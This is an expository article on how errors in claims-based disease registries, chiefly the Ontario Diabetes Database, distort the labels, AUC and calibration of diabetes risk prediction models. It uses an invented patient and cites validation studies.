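# Label errors in claims-based disease registries and their effect on risk prediction models

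## How billing records become a disease registry and then a training label

A claims-based disease registry is a list of the people in a population who have a certain disease, with a starting date for each. Analysts compile it from claims data, the records that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies create to get paid, without examining the people listed. They apply a case definition, a rule that uses the diagnosis codes in those records to classify each person as having the disease or not. Health systems use these registries to count cases and plan services. Researchers also train machine-learning models on them to predict who will be added to the registry in the coming years.

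A risk prediction model learns from labels, a yes or no for each person in the training data. If the labels come from a registry, mistakes in the registry carry over into what the model learns. They usually affect its test score too, because researchers tend to test the model on other people from the same registry. A label error is any difference between the labeled outcome and the person's true outcome, in status or date.

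The Ontario Diabetes Database is a well-documented example. It covers Canada's most populous province, where a public insurer, the Ontario Health Insurance Plan (OHIP), pays for the care of virtually every resident. It lists people diagnosed with diabetes since 1991 and groups type 1 and type 2 together. An invented patient can illustrate how people are added to the database and most of what can go wrong in the process.

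### From a blood test to a claim

Helen is 52 and has lived in Ontario all her life. On 18 November 2013 a routine blood test puts her fasting glucose at 7.4 millimoles per litre, and a repeat test on 9 December gives 7.6. Lipscombe, Hwee and colleagues (2018) counted two fasting readings of 7.0 or more as diabetes when they searched medical charts for *Identifying diabetes cases from administrative data*. The chart search was their reference standard, the better source against which researchers check a case definition. Helen receives her clinical diagnosis on 16 December, when her family doctor tells her that she has type 2 diabetes. She may have had the disease for much longer, since type 2 diabetes can go without symptoms for up to ten years (Wilson, Rosella and colleagues, 2010, *The effectiveness and efficiency of diabetes screening in Ontario, Canada*).

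So far, the insurer's records hold little more than the laboratory's bills for two glucose tests. The fee codes on those bills show that the tests took place, but not the results or even whether Helen had fasted. The results go to a separate provincial laboratory database.

The first relevant record is the claim that the doctor sends OHIP to get paid for the visit of 16 December. It contains Helen's health number, the date, a fee code for the service and a diagnosis code for the reason for the visit. For diabetes that code is 250, from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, and the doctor can enter it without a laboratory result. Claims differ somewhat between provinces. *Incidence and prevalence, and medication use among adults living with dermatomyositis* reports that a claim in Alberta has room for three diagnosis codes, and that the claims database also includes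 "shadow billing", the records that doctors file when they are not paid per visit.

In Ontario, hospitals write a longer document, the discharge abstract, with up to 25 diagnosis codes per stay (*Preventable Diabetic Complications After a Cancer Diagnosis in Patients With Diabetes*). Both kinds of record usually lack the doctor's notes, laboratory results and clinical measurements (Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting adverse outcomes due to diabetes complications with machine learning*). Prescription records help only in part. Ontario's public drug plan covers people aged 65 and over and those on social assistance, so its claims don't include the tablets that Helen starts taking.

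### The rule, and the date it leaves open

On 14 April 2014 Helen comes back for a follow-up, and the doctor again writes 250. She now meets the rule of one hospital record or two physician claims with a diabetes code within two years, which Hux, Ivis and colleagues (2002) checked against primary care charts in *Diabetes in Ontario*. They also tried a looser rule that accepts any single record. Requiring a second claim screens out some stray codes but misses people whose doctor wrote the code only once. Hospital records have no such safeguard, so if Helen had broken a hip in 2012 and the abstract had listed diabetes in any of its diagnosis fields, that record alone would have put her in the database.

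Gestational diabetes has codes similar to those for other diabetes but is usually temporary, so the database leaves out diabetes records that fall close to a pregnancy-related hospital record. Wilson and colleagues give the margin as 90 days before and 120 days after, while Health Quality Ontario's *Chronic disease cohorts-diabetes* (2016) gives 120 days before and 180 days after.

The main rule has changed as well. In the 2016 version, a single claim with one of the fee codes for diabetes care is enough. For data up to December 2020, *Technical Appendix* (Kenaszchuk, Fazli and colleagues) describes a rule of two such claims within one year, a claim for a diabetes drug, or a hospital code. *Association of prior outpatient diabetes screening with cardiovascular events and mortality* required three diabetes claims within a year. Helen, who has two ordinary claims four months apart, is a case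 under the 2002 and 2016 rules but not under the three-claim rule, unless a third claim follows by December 2014. So two studies that cite the Ontario Diabetes Database may have used different lists.

The rule determines who is a case but not which day counts as the start of the disease, and published accounts of the Ontario database differ on that date. Wilson and colleagues used the contact that met the criteria, which for Helen is the second claim, on 14 April 2014. *Depression-related weight change and incident diabetes in a community sample* used the first of the two visits, which for her is 16 December 2013. *Self-reported diabetes is associated with self-management behaviour* used the earliest record with a diabetes code, which is the same December day for Helen but can differ from the first of the two visits for other patients. Alberta applies the same two-claim rule, and accounts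 there differ too. The program code in ICDC/AKDN's *Defining the Diabetes Cohort* (2010), by two Alberta research groups, takes the earlier claim, while *Patterns of engagement with the health care system* takes the date on which the patient met the criteria. It is unclear whether practice in Ontario changed between studies or researchers described the same practice differently. Either way, anyone who uses a recorded diagnosis date (the date that the registry assigns to the start of the disease) has to find out which convention produced it.

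One more step separates incident cases, people who newly develop the disease, from prevalent cases, who already had it. A code's first appearance in claims can mean only that the records do not go back far enough. Analysts therefore require a lookback period, an earlier stretch of records free of the disease. Hux and colleagues counted people as incident if they first met the criteria after at least two years of observation. The Alberta program requires three years but counts cases in children under three as new regardless. A Quebec study, *Optimal strategy to identify incidence of diagnostic of diabetes using administrative data*, had ten years of earlier records to search. A longer lookback catches more prevalent cases but leaves fewer years of data in which to find incident ones. Helen has more than two decades of Ontario records without a diabetes code, so she counts as incident under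 any of these rules.

### Cutting the record into windows

A model that predicts disease onset needs inputs from well before onset. Researchers divide each person's record into an observation window that supplies the inputs, a buffer excluded from the inputs, and a target window in which they check whether the outcome occurred. The buffer leaves time to act on a prediction and keeps out the visits and tests that lead directly up to a diagnosis.

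Ravaut, Harish and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data*, paired two years of history with a yes-or-no label for diabetes onset five years later, and moved the whole arrangement forward three months at a time. They removed people who already had a diagnosis. A patient followed through 2013 and 2014 can thus supply up to eight training examples, of which at most one is a yes. Where Helen's yes falls depends on the dating convention:

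| Recorded diagnosis date | Observation window | Buffer | Target window labelled "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2013 (first claim) | October 2006 to September 2008 | October 2008 to September 2013 | October to December 2013 |
| 14 April 2014 (second claim) | April 2007 to March 2009 | April 2009 to March 2014 | April to June 2014 |

Under the second convention, the example that ends in the very quarter of her clinical diagnosis carries the label "no".

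An earlier design, used in *Diabetes Mellitus Forecasting Using Population Health Data in Ontario, Canada* (Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2019), ended the observation window between one and ten years before the recorded date. For people without diabetes, the study drew dates to match the spread of dates among the cases. In this design, an error in the recorded date changes the period the inputs cover, not the label. With a one-year buffer and the April date, Helen's observation window closes on 14 April 2013, only eight months before her clinical diagnosis.

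### Five ways for the label to be wrong

Small changes to Helen's story would produce each kind of error. Suppose the repeat test had been normal and the doctor had ruled out diabetes, but had written code 250 on both claims because diabetes was the reason for the visits. Helen would then be a false case. Because the database is cumulative, she would stay in it, and the model would be trained on a healthy woman's history as an example of what precedes diabetes.

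Suppose instead that Helen is diagnosed with diabetes, but the April visit deals mostly with her blood pressure, so the doctor codes hypertension. If she has no second diabetes claim within two years and no hospital record of diabetes, she is a missed case. She is labeled "no" in every target window and can even end up in the comparison group, which in the 2019 design consisted of people the database had not flagged. The same happens if she never has the blood test. In that situation, the "no" is a label error if the model is meant to predict diabetes, but not if it is meant to predict a physician's diagnosis.

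The convention alone can make a recorded date too late, as with the April date, but gaps in care can delay it much further. If Helen sees no doctor between December 2013 and February 2016, then returns that June, the December and February claims are 26 months apart, too far to make a pair, so the registry pairs February with June. Even if it uses the first claim of the pair, her recorded date is more than two years late. The observation window ends one year before that date, in February 2015, so the inputs include fourteen months of life with diagnosed diabetes. Unless the researchers remove it, they also include the December claim with code 250, and the model would be predicting a diagnosis already recorded in its inputs.

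A single premature code can cause the opposite error. Suppose that in March 2012 the doctor had ordered a glucose test, written 250 on the claim, and found nothing. The genuine diagnosis 21 months later completes the pair, and a registry that uses the first claim dates her diabetes too early, to March 2012. In the sliding design, with target windows from January 2013 onwards, she is excluded as already diagnosed, so a true new case is lost. In the backward design she remains, but a forecast that the researchers describe as one year ahead is actually two years and nine months ahead.

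The last error concerns a different Helen, who was diagnosed with diabetes in Nova Scotia in 2006 and moved to Ontario in September 2011. She sees doctors there only about other complaints until December 2013, when she has her first Ontario diabetes claim. The two-year lookback finds no earlier claim for diabetes, so the registry counts her old case as new. She does have diabetes, and the claims are correct. But with a one-year buffer, the fifteen months of Ontario records in her observation window would describe someone who has had the disease for years.

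These errors need not occur at random. Because two claims require two visits, a person who sees a doctor every month has more chances to collect a second code, rightly or wrongly, than a person who goes once in three years. Label error that is more likely for people with certain characteristics is called feature-dependent error. It matters for prediction because the number of visits is often one of the model's inputs.

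### Measuring the rule and measuring the model

Two sets of measures are in use, each based on a different standard. The first compares a case definition with a reference standard. For example, suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 truly have diabetes, and a rule lists 80 of them along with 45 of the other 900. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the rule finds, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves out, is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of listed people who truly have the disease, is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

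PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. Among 1,000 younger people, only 20 of whom have diabetes, the same rule would find 16 of the 20 and wrongly list 49 others. PPV would fall to 25%, even though the rule's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. According to Lipscombe and colleagues, researchers who want to assemble a group of people with diabetes should put specificity and PPV first, while those who want to exclude people with existing diabetes need sensitivity. A training set needs all three, because people on the list are labeled as having diabetes and everyone else is labeled as not having it.

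The second set compares a model's predictions with the labels. Suppose a model ranks five people from highest to lowest risk, and the second and third are cases. The AUC is the chance that a random case ranks above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The case ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs of a case and a non-case, so the AUC is 0.67. (Some papers multiply it by 100.) Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. To calculate it, we go down the list, find the share of people so far who are cases each time we reach a case, and average those shares. Here they are one half and two thirds, so average precision is 0.58. Replacing each non-case with ten that have the same score leaves the AUC at 0.67 but lowers average precision to 0.13. The two measures can therefore give very different impressions of the same model when the outcome is as rare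 as new diabetes within three months.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 2% risk of diabetes for each of 1,000 people, and 20 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated for that group. But the observed frequency normally comes from the registry. If the registry contains only 16 of the 20 cases and no false ones, the model will appear to overstate the risk by a quarter even though it is well calibrated.

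## What theory predicts when labels are wrong

How much label errors harm a prediction model depends on how many there are and whether the model's inputs predict them. Errors unrelated to the inputs are easier to analyse. In that situation, the registry has the same probability of missing each true case and another, much smaller probability of wrongly listing each person without the disease, regardless of age, general health or number of doctor visits. No real registry works like this, but the assumption leads to exact formulas for what a model loses even under favourable conditions.

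### Errors unrelated to the inputs

Take a group of people without diabetes who each have a true risk r of developing it in the coming year. A member of this group can enter the registry as a new case in two ways. Either they develop diabetes and the case definition finds them, which has probability sensitivity × r, or they stay healthy and the definition lists them anyway, which has probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − r). The risk that appears in the registry is the sum:

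recorded risk = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the definition finds 86% of new cases and wrongly lists 0.3% of healthy people each year.

| True yearly risk | Share recorded as true cases | Share recorded as false cases | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.086% | 0.300% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 0.86% | 0.297% | 1.16% |
| 2.1% | 1.81% | 0.294% | 2.10% |
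| 5% | 4.30% | 0.285% | 4.59% |
| 20% | 17.20% | 0.240% | 17.44% |

Recorded risk rises linearly with true risk, with a slope equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.857. Because this slope is positive, a model that learned the recorded risks perfectly would still rank everyone in the right order. But it would overstate risks below about 2.1% and understate those above, and the fifty-fold difference between a risk of 0.1% and one of 5% would shrink to about twelve-fold. In the lowest-risk group, nearly four out of five recorded cases are false. A clinic that wants to invite everyone whose true risk exceeds 5% would have to set the model's cut-off at about 4.6%.

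Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula in which the two error rates may differ from person to person, as long as they add up to less than one. If they added up to one, the line would be flat and the labels would contain no information about the disease. Subtracting the false-entry rate from the recorded risk and dividing by the slope gives the true risk, so anyone who knows both error rates, and knows that they are the same for everybody, can correct the calibration.

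Van Os, Kanning and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in Dutch primary care records, which are electronic health records rather than claims. In *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, they predicted first heart attacks and strokes in 89,491 patients. They trained the same kind of model on several definitions of the outcome and tested each version against one reference definition, which counted either a diagnosis code or a relevant prescription. The C-statistic, a version of the AUC for outcomes that unfold over time, stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, but calibration depended on how many events a definition picked up. Diagnosis codes alone identified events in 3.4% of patients, compared with 7.5% under the reference definition, and the model trained on them badly underestimated risk. Prescriptions alone also identified events in 7.5% of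 patients, and that model was almost perfectly calibrated. However, the reference definition was itself imperfect because it counted prescriptions of aspirin, which Dutch doctors also gave as a painkiller, so the study doesn't show how well the models predicted true events.

### Why new cases are fragile

The effect of a 0.3% false-entry rate depends on the number of true cases relative to false ones. Because there are few true cases in any single year, even this low rate can matter.

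If 0.8% of 100,000 people without diabetes develop it within a year, there are 800 new cases, and the definition finds 86% of them, or 688. If it also wrongly lists 0.1% of the 99,200 people who don't develop diabetes, it adds 99 false cases and the PPV is about 87%. If it wrongly lists 0.3%, there are 298 false cases and the PPV drops to about 70%. Specificity is above 99.5% either way.

False positives affect a list of prevalent cases much less. Among 100,000 people of whom 10,000 already have diabetes, the same definition would find 8,600 and wrongly list 270, for a PPV of 97%. This list is easy to confuse with the yearly list of new cases, which a model of disease onset trains on. False entries accumulate in a registry that never removes anyone, and a rate of 0.3% a year adds up to roughly 3% of healthy people after ten years. A registry can therefore have a specificity of 97% when everyone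 ever listed is counted, while 30% of the new cases it lists each year are wrong.

Label errors also distort the count of new cases. With the higher false-entry rate, the registry records 986 new cases, about 23% more than the true 800, even though it misses 112 of those 800. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes the same two distortions in health records, where the imperfect sensitivity and specificity of diagnosis codes bias both the measured frequency of a disease and the measured relative risk between groups.

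### What the errors do to the AUC

When the test labels come from the registry, the AUC compares a random listed person with a random unlisted one, instead of a true case with a true non-case. Let a be the share of false cases among the listed (one minus the PPV) and b the share of missed cases among the unlisted. Then there are four possible pairs:

| Listed person | Unlisted person | Share of pairs | Chance that the listed person ranks higher |
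|---|---|---|---|
| True case | Healthy | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUC |
| True case | Missed case | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| False case | Healthy | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| False case | Missed case | ab | 1 − true AUC |

The middle rows are coin tosses because both people have the same true status. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round, so a good model loses points for ranking the pair correctly. The last column relies on the assumption that errors are unrelated to the inputs, since only then do false cases look to the model like any other healthy people, and missed cases like any other cases. Multiplying across each row and adding up gives:

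measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* for a broader family of label errors that includes the kind assumed here. The formula means that the measured AUC exceeds 0.5, the value expected from guessing, by 1 − a − b times as much as the true AUC does.

In the example with 0.3% false entries, a is 0.302 and b is 0.001. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.76 if there were 0.1% false entries. Even a perfect model would have a measured AUC of only 0.85 with 0.3% false entries. Nearly all of the loss comes from the false cases. The 112 missed cases have little effect because they are a tiny share of the roughly 99,000 unlisted people.

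Label errors lower average precision at the top of the ranking. The recorded-risk formula holds for any group of people, including the 100 a model ranks highest. If 20 of those 100 truly develop diabetes, the registry will record about 17 cases on average.

The formula also implies that the model with the highest AUC on the wrong labels has the highest AUC on the right ones, so in principle researchers can train on the registry as it is without knowing the error rates. In practice they have finite data, and random errors make the pattern harder to find. Menon and colleagues' guarantee for the trained model contains a penalty of 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.4 in the example. They also tested the theory by flipping labels at random in several standard data sets and scoring the trained models on correct labels. On a spam-filtering task, flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative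 ones lowered the AUC from 0.975 to 0.951. On handwritten digits, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.988.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the tasks were far easier than predicting diabetes and the same flip rates would do severe damage with a rare outcome. If the registry in the example wrongly listed 40% of healthy people, 98% of its new cases would be false.

### When visits predict the errors

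*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) calls the kind of error considered so far class-dependent noise. It calls feature-dependent error instance-dependent noise and gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. In a registry, this noise more often comes from the number of visits, since each visit is a chance for a patient to receive a code.

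Label errors can reverse the order of two patients' risks when the error rates depend on how often patients see a doctor. Suppose one person goes monthly and has a true yearly risk of 1%. For patients like this, the registry's definition finds 95% of new cases and wrongly lists 1% of the healthy, so the recorded risk is 1.9%. Another person rarely goes and has a true risk of 2%, but for such patients the definition finds only 60% of new cases and wrongly lists 0.05% of the healthy, so the recorded risk is about 1.2%. A model that learns the recorded risks perfectly will rank the first person as higher risk, and more data won't help, because the model already predicts correctly who gets recorded.

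Some kinds of feature-dependent error leave the ranking of people by risk unchanged. Menon and colleagues proved in 2016 that this happens if the chance of an error depends on a person's characteristics only through their true risk, is greatest where the outcome is most uncertain, and meets a further condition on how the two error rates change relative to each other. Another of their theorems allows the errors to vary freely between people, as long as each person's label is equally likely to flip in either direction and does so less than half the time, but it preserves only the classification of people as above or below a 50% risk. Neither theorem offers much reassurance here, because people visit doctors for many reasons unrelated to their risk of diabetes, registries miss a far larger share of cases than the share of healthy people they mislabel, and doctors offer prevention before a person's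 yearly risk reaches 50%.

The AUC formula also fails when label error depends on the features, and the measured AUC can then be too high. Suppose that 50,000 people visit often and 50,000 rarely, and that 500 in each group develop diabetes. Visit frequency then contains no information about the disease, so a model that ranks people by it alone has a true AUC of 0.50. Suppose also that the registry lists 450 of the cases and 250 healthy people among the frequent visitors, but only 300 of the cases and 50 healthy people among the rare visitors. Two thirds of the 1,050 listed people are then frequent visitors, compared with half of everyone else, and the model's measured AUC is 0.58.

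A second model, with a true AUC of 0.60, might rank people by something that predicts diabetes but is unrelated to visits. The errors are still random for this model, so the formula applies and gives a measured AUC of 0.57. A researcher who compares the two models on registry labels would choose the first, which does not predict diabetes. Most real models use both kinds of information. The errors they cannot predict lower the measured AUC and the errors they can predict raise it, so it may fall only a little, or rise, while the model gets worse at finding the disease.

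This also explains why the literature seems inconsistent about the direction of the bias. The AUC formula implies that wrong labels make a good model look worse than it is. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), however, performance measured on noisy labels can substantially overstate accuracy on clean data. Either can happen, depending on how well the model can predict the label errors as well as the disease.

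Some evidence suggests that the gain can be large. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms, using hospital data and labels from ultrasound reports. Some reports left the field for a finding empty. When the researchers counted empty fields as "no disease", the AUC was 0.730 for a leaking aortic valve and 0.765 for fluid around the heart. When they used only reports with the field filled in, the AUCs fell to 0.634 and 0.680. The choice made no difference for findings that nearly every report graded. Patients with a completed field are a selected group, so the lower figures are not necessarily correct, and the researchers treat the two estimates as bounds.

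Information about care could plausibly be this useful to a model. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. Survival is hard to mislabel, so this result is not an example of label error. But if the care process predicts an outcome that clinicians don't define this well, it should be at least as good at predicting one that exists only once a doctor records it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue more generally in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

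Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when label errors harm one group of patients more than another. They studied only missed cases, assuming that tests are accurate and that everyone untested is labeled negative. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same relation between characteristics and disease, testing one group less creates no difference in AUC between them, though the model may be equally poor for both. In simulations with ten patient characteristics where one group was at higher risk, the gap in AUC grew as doctors tested the high-risk group less. The gap never exceeded 0.01 when doctors tested the low-risk group less, because that group had few cases to miss.

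The signs of disease may also differ between groups. Heart attacks, for example, can present differently in women and men. If doctors use the signs that matter in each group but set a higher threshold for testing one group, they miss that group's lower-risk cases first and the ranking holds. If they judge women by the signs typical of men, they miss women at every level of risk, which creates a gap between the groups. The proofs assume that the inputs separate cases from non-cases perfectly, which is never true of diabetes onset, so their results are useful as a guide to what to look for but are not guaranteed to hold. Chang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a model trained on such labels underestimates the risk of people who get few tests, and doctors who follow the model then test them even less.

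The usual robustness check shows only whether a model tolerates random label errors, which theory describes as the milder kind. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe*, which used electronic health records, reports that a chart review found the diagnosis codes about 80% accurate. To test whether the errors mattered, the researchers flipped the labels of a random 20% of cancer patients and an equal number of people without cancer, then retrained the model. They did this ten times.

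Statisticians call the harder kind of error covariate-related misclassification, and some of their methods assume that part of it doesn't occur. According to *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), existing frameworks for checking how outcome errors bias a classifier's predictions assume perfect specificity, meaning no false cases. Methods for positive-unlabeled data, in which every listed case is real and everyone else's status is unknown, make the same assumption. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) corrects the AUC using an estimate of each person's chance of receiving a label, and the method often worked well even after the researchers added considerable noise to those estimates. That result is encouraging for missed cases, but the method doesn't correct for false cases, which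 did nearly all the damage to the AUC in the diabetes example.

### Late dates and leaked information

Late diagnosis dates can also inflate a model's score. As with Helen's gap in care, they can put months of already diagnosed diabetes into an observation window that counts back from the recorded date. Those months may contain eye examinations, visits to a diabetes specialist and repeated blood tests. These predict diabetes in the training data, so a model will learn to use them.

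The AUC averages over cases, so the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 20% of recorded new cases have dates late enough for signs of treatment to enter the window, and the model ranks these people above 99% of non-cases. It ranks the remaining 80%, who truly have no diagnosis yet, above 75% of non-cases. The measured AUC is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.75, or about 0.80. But a prevention program wants to reach only people who have not yet been diagnosed, and for them the model's AUC is 0.75. Testing on held-out patients from the same registry won't reveal the difference, because their dates are late in the same way.

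A buffer removes the problem for any delay shorter than the buffer. If a registry uses the second claim as the diagnosis date, the two-claim rule alone can make that date up to two years late, and gaps in care can delay it further. The five-year buffer in the later Ontario model covers a two-year delay, but a one-year buffer does not. A longer buffer also limits the model to older information. Diagnosis dates that are too early instead push the window further back than intended, which makes prediction harder and makes the model look worse than it would at the stated horizon.

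### Inputs that define the label

The second-claim convention can also put part of the label's definition among the model's inputs. Suppose Helen's two diabetes claims had fallen in December 2013 and June 2015. Claims eighteen months apart make a valid pair, so her recorded date is in June 2015. With a one-year buffer, the observation window ends in June 2014 and includes the December claim with code 250. Everyone with such a claim needs only one more to become a case, so the model can learn to use the first claim as a predictor without learning anything about how diabetes develops. It will even predict some false cases. If both codes came from visits at which the doctor ruled out diabetes, the first code still predicts the second, and the prediction is scored as correct in testing.

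Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, showed that a model trained on a circular label can depend entirely on the input that defines the label. They used clinical measurements, rather than claims data, from 620 patients in a German intensive care unit. The outcome was a liver failure score, which doctors assign by comparing the level of bilirubin in the blood with fixed thresholds. A statistical model with four other measurements as inputs explained 26% of the variation in the score. Adding bilirubin raised this to 100%, the influence of the other four measurements vanished, and the fitted curve had steps at exactly the thresholds in the definition.

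They then trained a neural network on 43 inputs, including bilirubin, and it reached 97% accuracy on test data. When they withheld bilirubin during testing, the network predicted a score of zero in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76%, about the same as always predicting zero. A network trained without bilirubin from the start also reached only 76%, so the other inputs may have been of little use by this measure.

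Hagmann and colleagues used the pattern to design a check that looks for a small set of inputs that reproduces the label almost perfectly, then tests whether adding that set removes the contribution of all the other inputs. A claims model is unlikely to fail so visibly, because one earlier diabetes claim is only part of the rule and most people who become cases have none in their observation window. The leak would therefore add to the score without making it perfect. Deleting code 250 from the inputs closes this leak, but it doesn't remove the eye examinations and specialist visits that a late date lets in under other codes.

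## Checks of case definitions against charts, laboratory tests and surveys

Calculating how label errors affect a model requires the case definition's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers get from validation studies. They use a reference standard to establish who in a sample has the disease, apply the case definition to the same people's claims, and count how often the two agree.

The measured accuracy of a case definition depends on whom the study samples. Most studies sample patients from doctors' practices, which leaves out people who never see a doctor and are the least likely to be given a wrong diagnosis code. These samples also contain a higher proportion of sick people than the general population. Because positive predictive value (PPV) rises with the frequency of the disease, such studies usually overestimate the registry's PPV.

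The reference standard also contains errors. A chart contains only what the doctor noticed and wrote down, and the claims come from the same doctor and often the same visits. A diabetes case that the doctor overlooked is therefore missing from both and is counted as a true negative. Leong, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition*, point out that physicians who volunteer their charts may be more interested in diabetes care and keep better records. Surveys rely instead on what people know about their own health, and people with less education or poorly controlled diabetes under-report the disease. None of the eleven studies in the review counted undiagnosed diabetes, which makes up about a third of all cases according to earlier estimates.

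### The Ontario charts

For the 2002 check of the Ontario rule, Hux and colleagues used 3,317 charts from 57 randomly selected physicians. For the 2018 check, Lipscombe and colleagues ran an automated search of the electronic charts of 152,177 adults who had seen their family doctor within the previous three years. Of these adults, 10.9% had diabetes.

| Rule | Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
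|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single hospital record or claim | 2002 | 90% | 92% | 61% |
| One hospital record, or two claims in two years | 2002 | 86% | 97% | 80% |
| One hospital record, or two claims in two years | 2018 | 89.3% | 97.6% | 81.9% |
| Two claims in one year | 2018 | 87.2% | 98.1% | 84.6% |
| Three claims in one year | 2018 | 79.9% | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| A hospital record or claim, plus a diabetes prescription or diabetes fee code | 2018 | 84.2% | 99.2% | 92.5% |

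The two checks of the standard rule agree well. A third Ontario check, included in Leong and colleagues' review, used 19,442 electronic charts and found a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 96.9%. Stricter rules list fewer people wrongly but miss more cases. Requiring three claims in a year, rather than using the standard rule, cuts the share of wrongly listed people from 2.4% to 0.9% but nearly doubles the share of missed cases.

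Checks elsewhere in North America gave similar specificities and more varied sensitivities. Leong and colleagues pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 82.3% and a specificity of 97.9%. Sensitivity was between 84% and 92% in the three studies that used charts and about 75% in the three that used surveys. In a Calgary study that used blood tests instead, the standard rule identified 79.1% of the people whose results met the criteria for diabetes.

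The PPV of 80% from 2002 depends on how common diabetes was in the sample, although it is often quoted as a property of the rule. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, it implies that about 12% of the sampled patients had diabetes, whereas the registry listed only 6.1% of Ontario's adults in 1998. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV for the registry would have been about 54%. PPV can also differ by age within a single study. Lipscombe and colleagues found that two claims in a year had a PPV of 84.6% for all adults but 70.4% for people aged 20 to 40, of whom only 2.1% had diabetes.

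False cases also accumulate with time. When Lipscombe and colleagues used only the latest year of records, a definition requiring a single diabetes claim wrongly flagged 0.8% of people without diabetes. With all records since 1991, it wrongly flagged 8.1%. For a definition requiring one hospital record or two claims within a year, the share rose from 0.2% to 2.2%.

Both chart studies tested the cumulative list of cases, but a model of disease onset depends on each year's new entries. As a crude conversion, if the 2.4% in the 2018 study built up evenly over 22 years of records, the registry wrongly added about 0.1% of healthy people a year. On the same assumption, the 2.9% in the 2002 study, which built up over roughly eight years, gives about 0.35% a year. In the earlier example with 800 true new cases per 100,000 people, false-entry rates of 0.1% and 0.3% gave PPVs of 87% and 70%. Based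 on the chart studies, the share of new labels that are false could therefore be as low as one in eight or as high as nearly one in three. The 91.4% for three claims in a year has the same limitation, although *Association of prior outpatient diabetes screening with cardiovascular events and mortality* quotes it for a group made up entirely of new cases.

### The estimate of 249,840 false cases

In *Importance of accurately identifying disease in studies using electronic health records*, Manuel, Rosella and Stukel (2010) made the best-known calculation of how many people the Ontario database lists wrongly. They applied the sensitivity of 86.1% and specificity of 97.1% from the 2002 check to the 2005 list, which contained 827,419 people, or 8.9% of Ontario's adults.

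Reversing the recorded-risk formula gives the true prevalence of diagnosed diabetes. Subtracting 2.9%, the share of people without diagnosed diabetes who are listed by mistake, from the recorded prevalence leaves 6.0%, and dividing that by 0.832 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) gives 7.2%. On that basis, 249,840 of the people listed did not have diagnosed diabetes, for a PPV of 69.8%, and the registry missed 93,102 people who did.

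Manuel and colleagues also recalculated the rate of HbA1c testing in a study of the quality of diabetes care. The test measures average blood glucose over the preceding months, and people with diabetes should have it regularly. The study found that 36,945 of 63,699 listed patients, or 58%, had been tested within a year. Manuel and colleagues estimated that only 38,186 of the patients truly had diabetes and therefore needed the test. Assuming that all the tests went to these patients, they put the corrected rate at 97%. The Health Council of Canada had used the 58% figure, among others, to conclude that diabetes care in Canada was possibly the worst in the OECD.

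Both results depend heavily on the assumed specificity. The table repeats the calculations with sensitivity held at 86.1%. The last column assumes that the registry listed 6.9% of the care study's source population, the share that the published correction implies.

| Assumed specificity | PPV of the 2005 list | People wrongly listed | True prevalence | Corrected testing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
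| 97.1% | 70% | 250,000 | 7.2% | 97% |
| 98% | 79% | 171,000 | 8.2% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 84,000 | 9.3% | 67% |

Raising specificity by two percentage points, to 99%, would remove two thirds of the false cases. The registry would then list fewer people than have diagnosed diabetes, so it would underestimate prevalence instead of overestimating it. The 2002 check cannot determine specificity precisely on its own because its sample was small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 96.5% to 97.7%, which corresponds to a range of about 304,000 to 197,000 false cases.

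The testing rate of 97% is hard to believe. According to Health Quality Ontario, the province's counts of HbA1c tests leave out those done in hospital laboratories, so almost every diagnosed patient in Ontario would have to have had the test outside hospital every year. With a specificity below about 97.0%, the corrected rate would exceed 100%.

This could mean that the assumed specificity was too low, or that some false cases were tested, contrary to the assumption that none were. Some false cases are people whose doctor suspected diabetes and ruled it out, perhaps with an HbA1c test. If one in five of the false cases had a test, the corrected rate would fall to 83% with no change in specificity.

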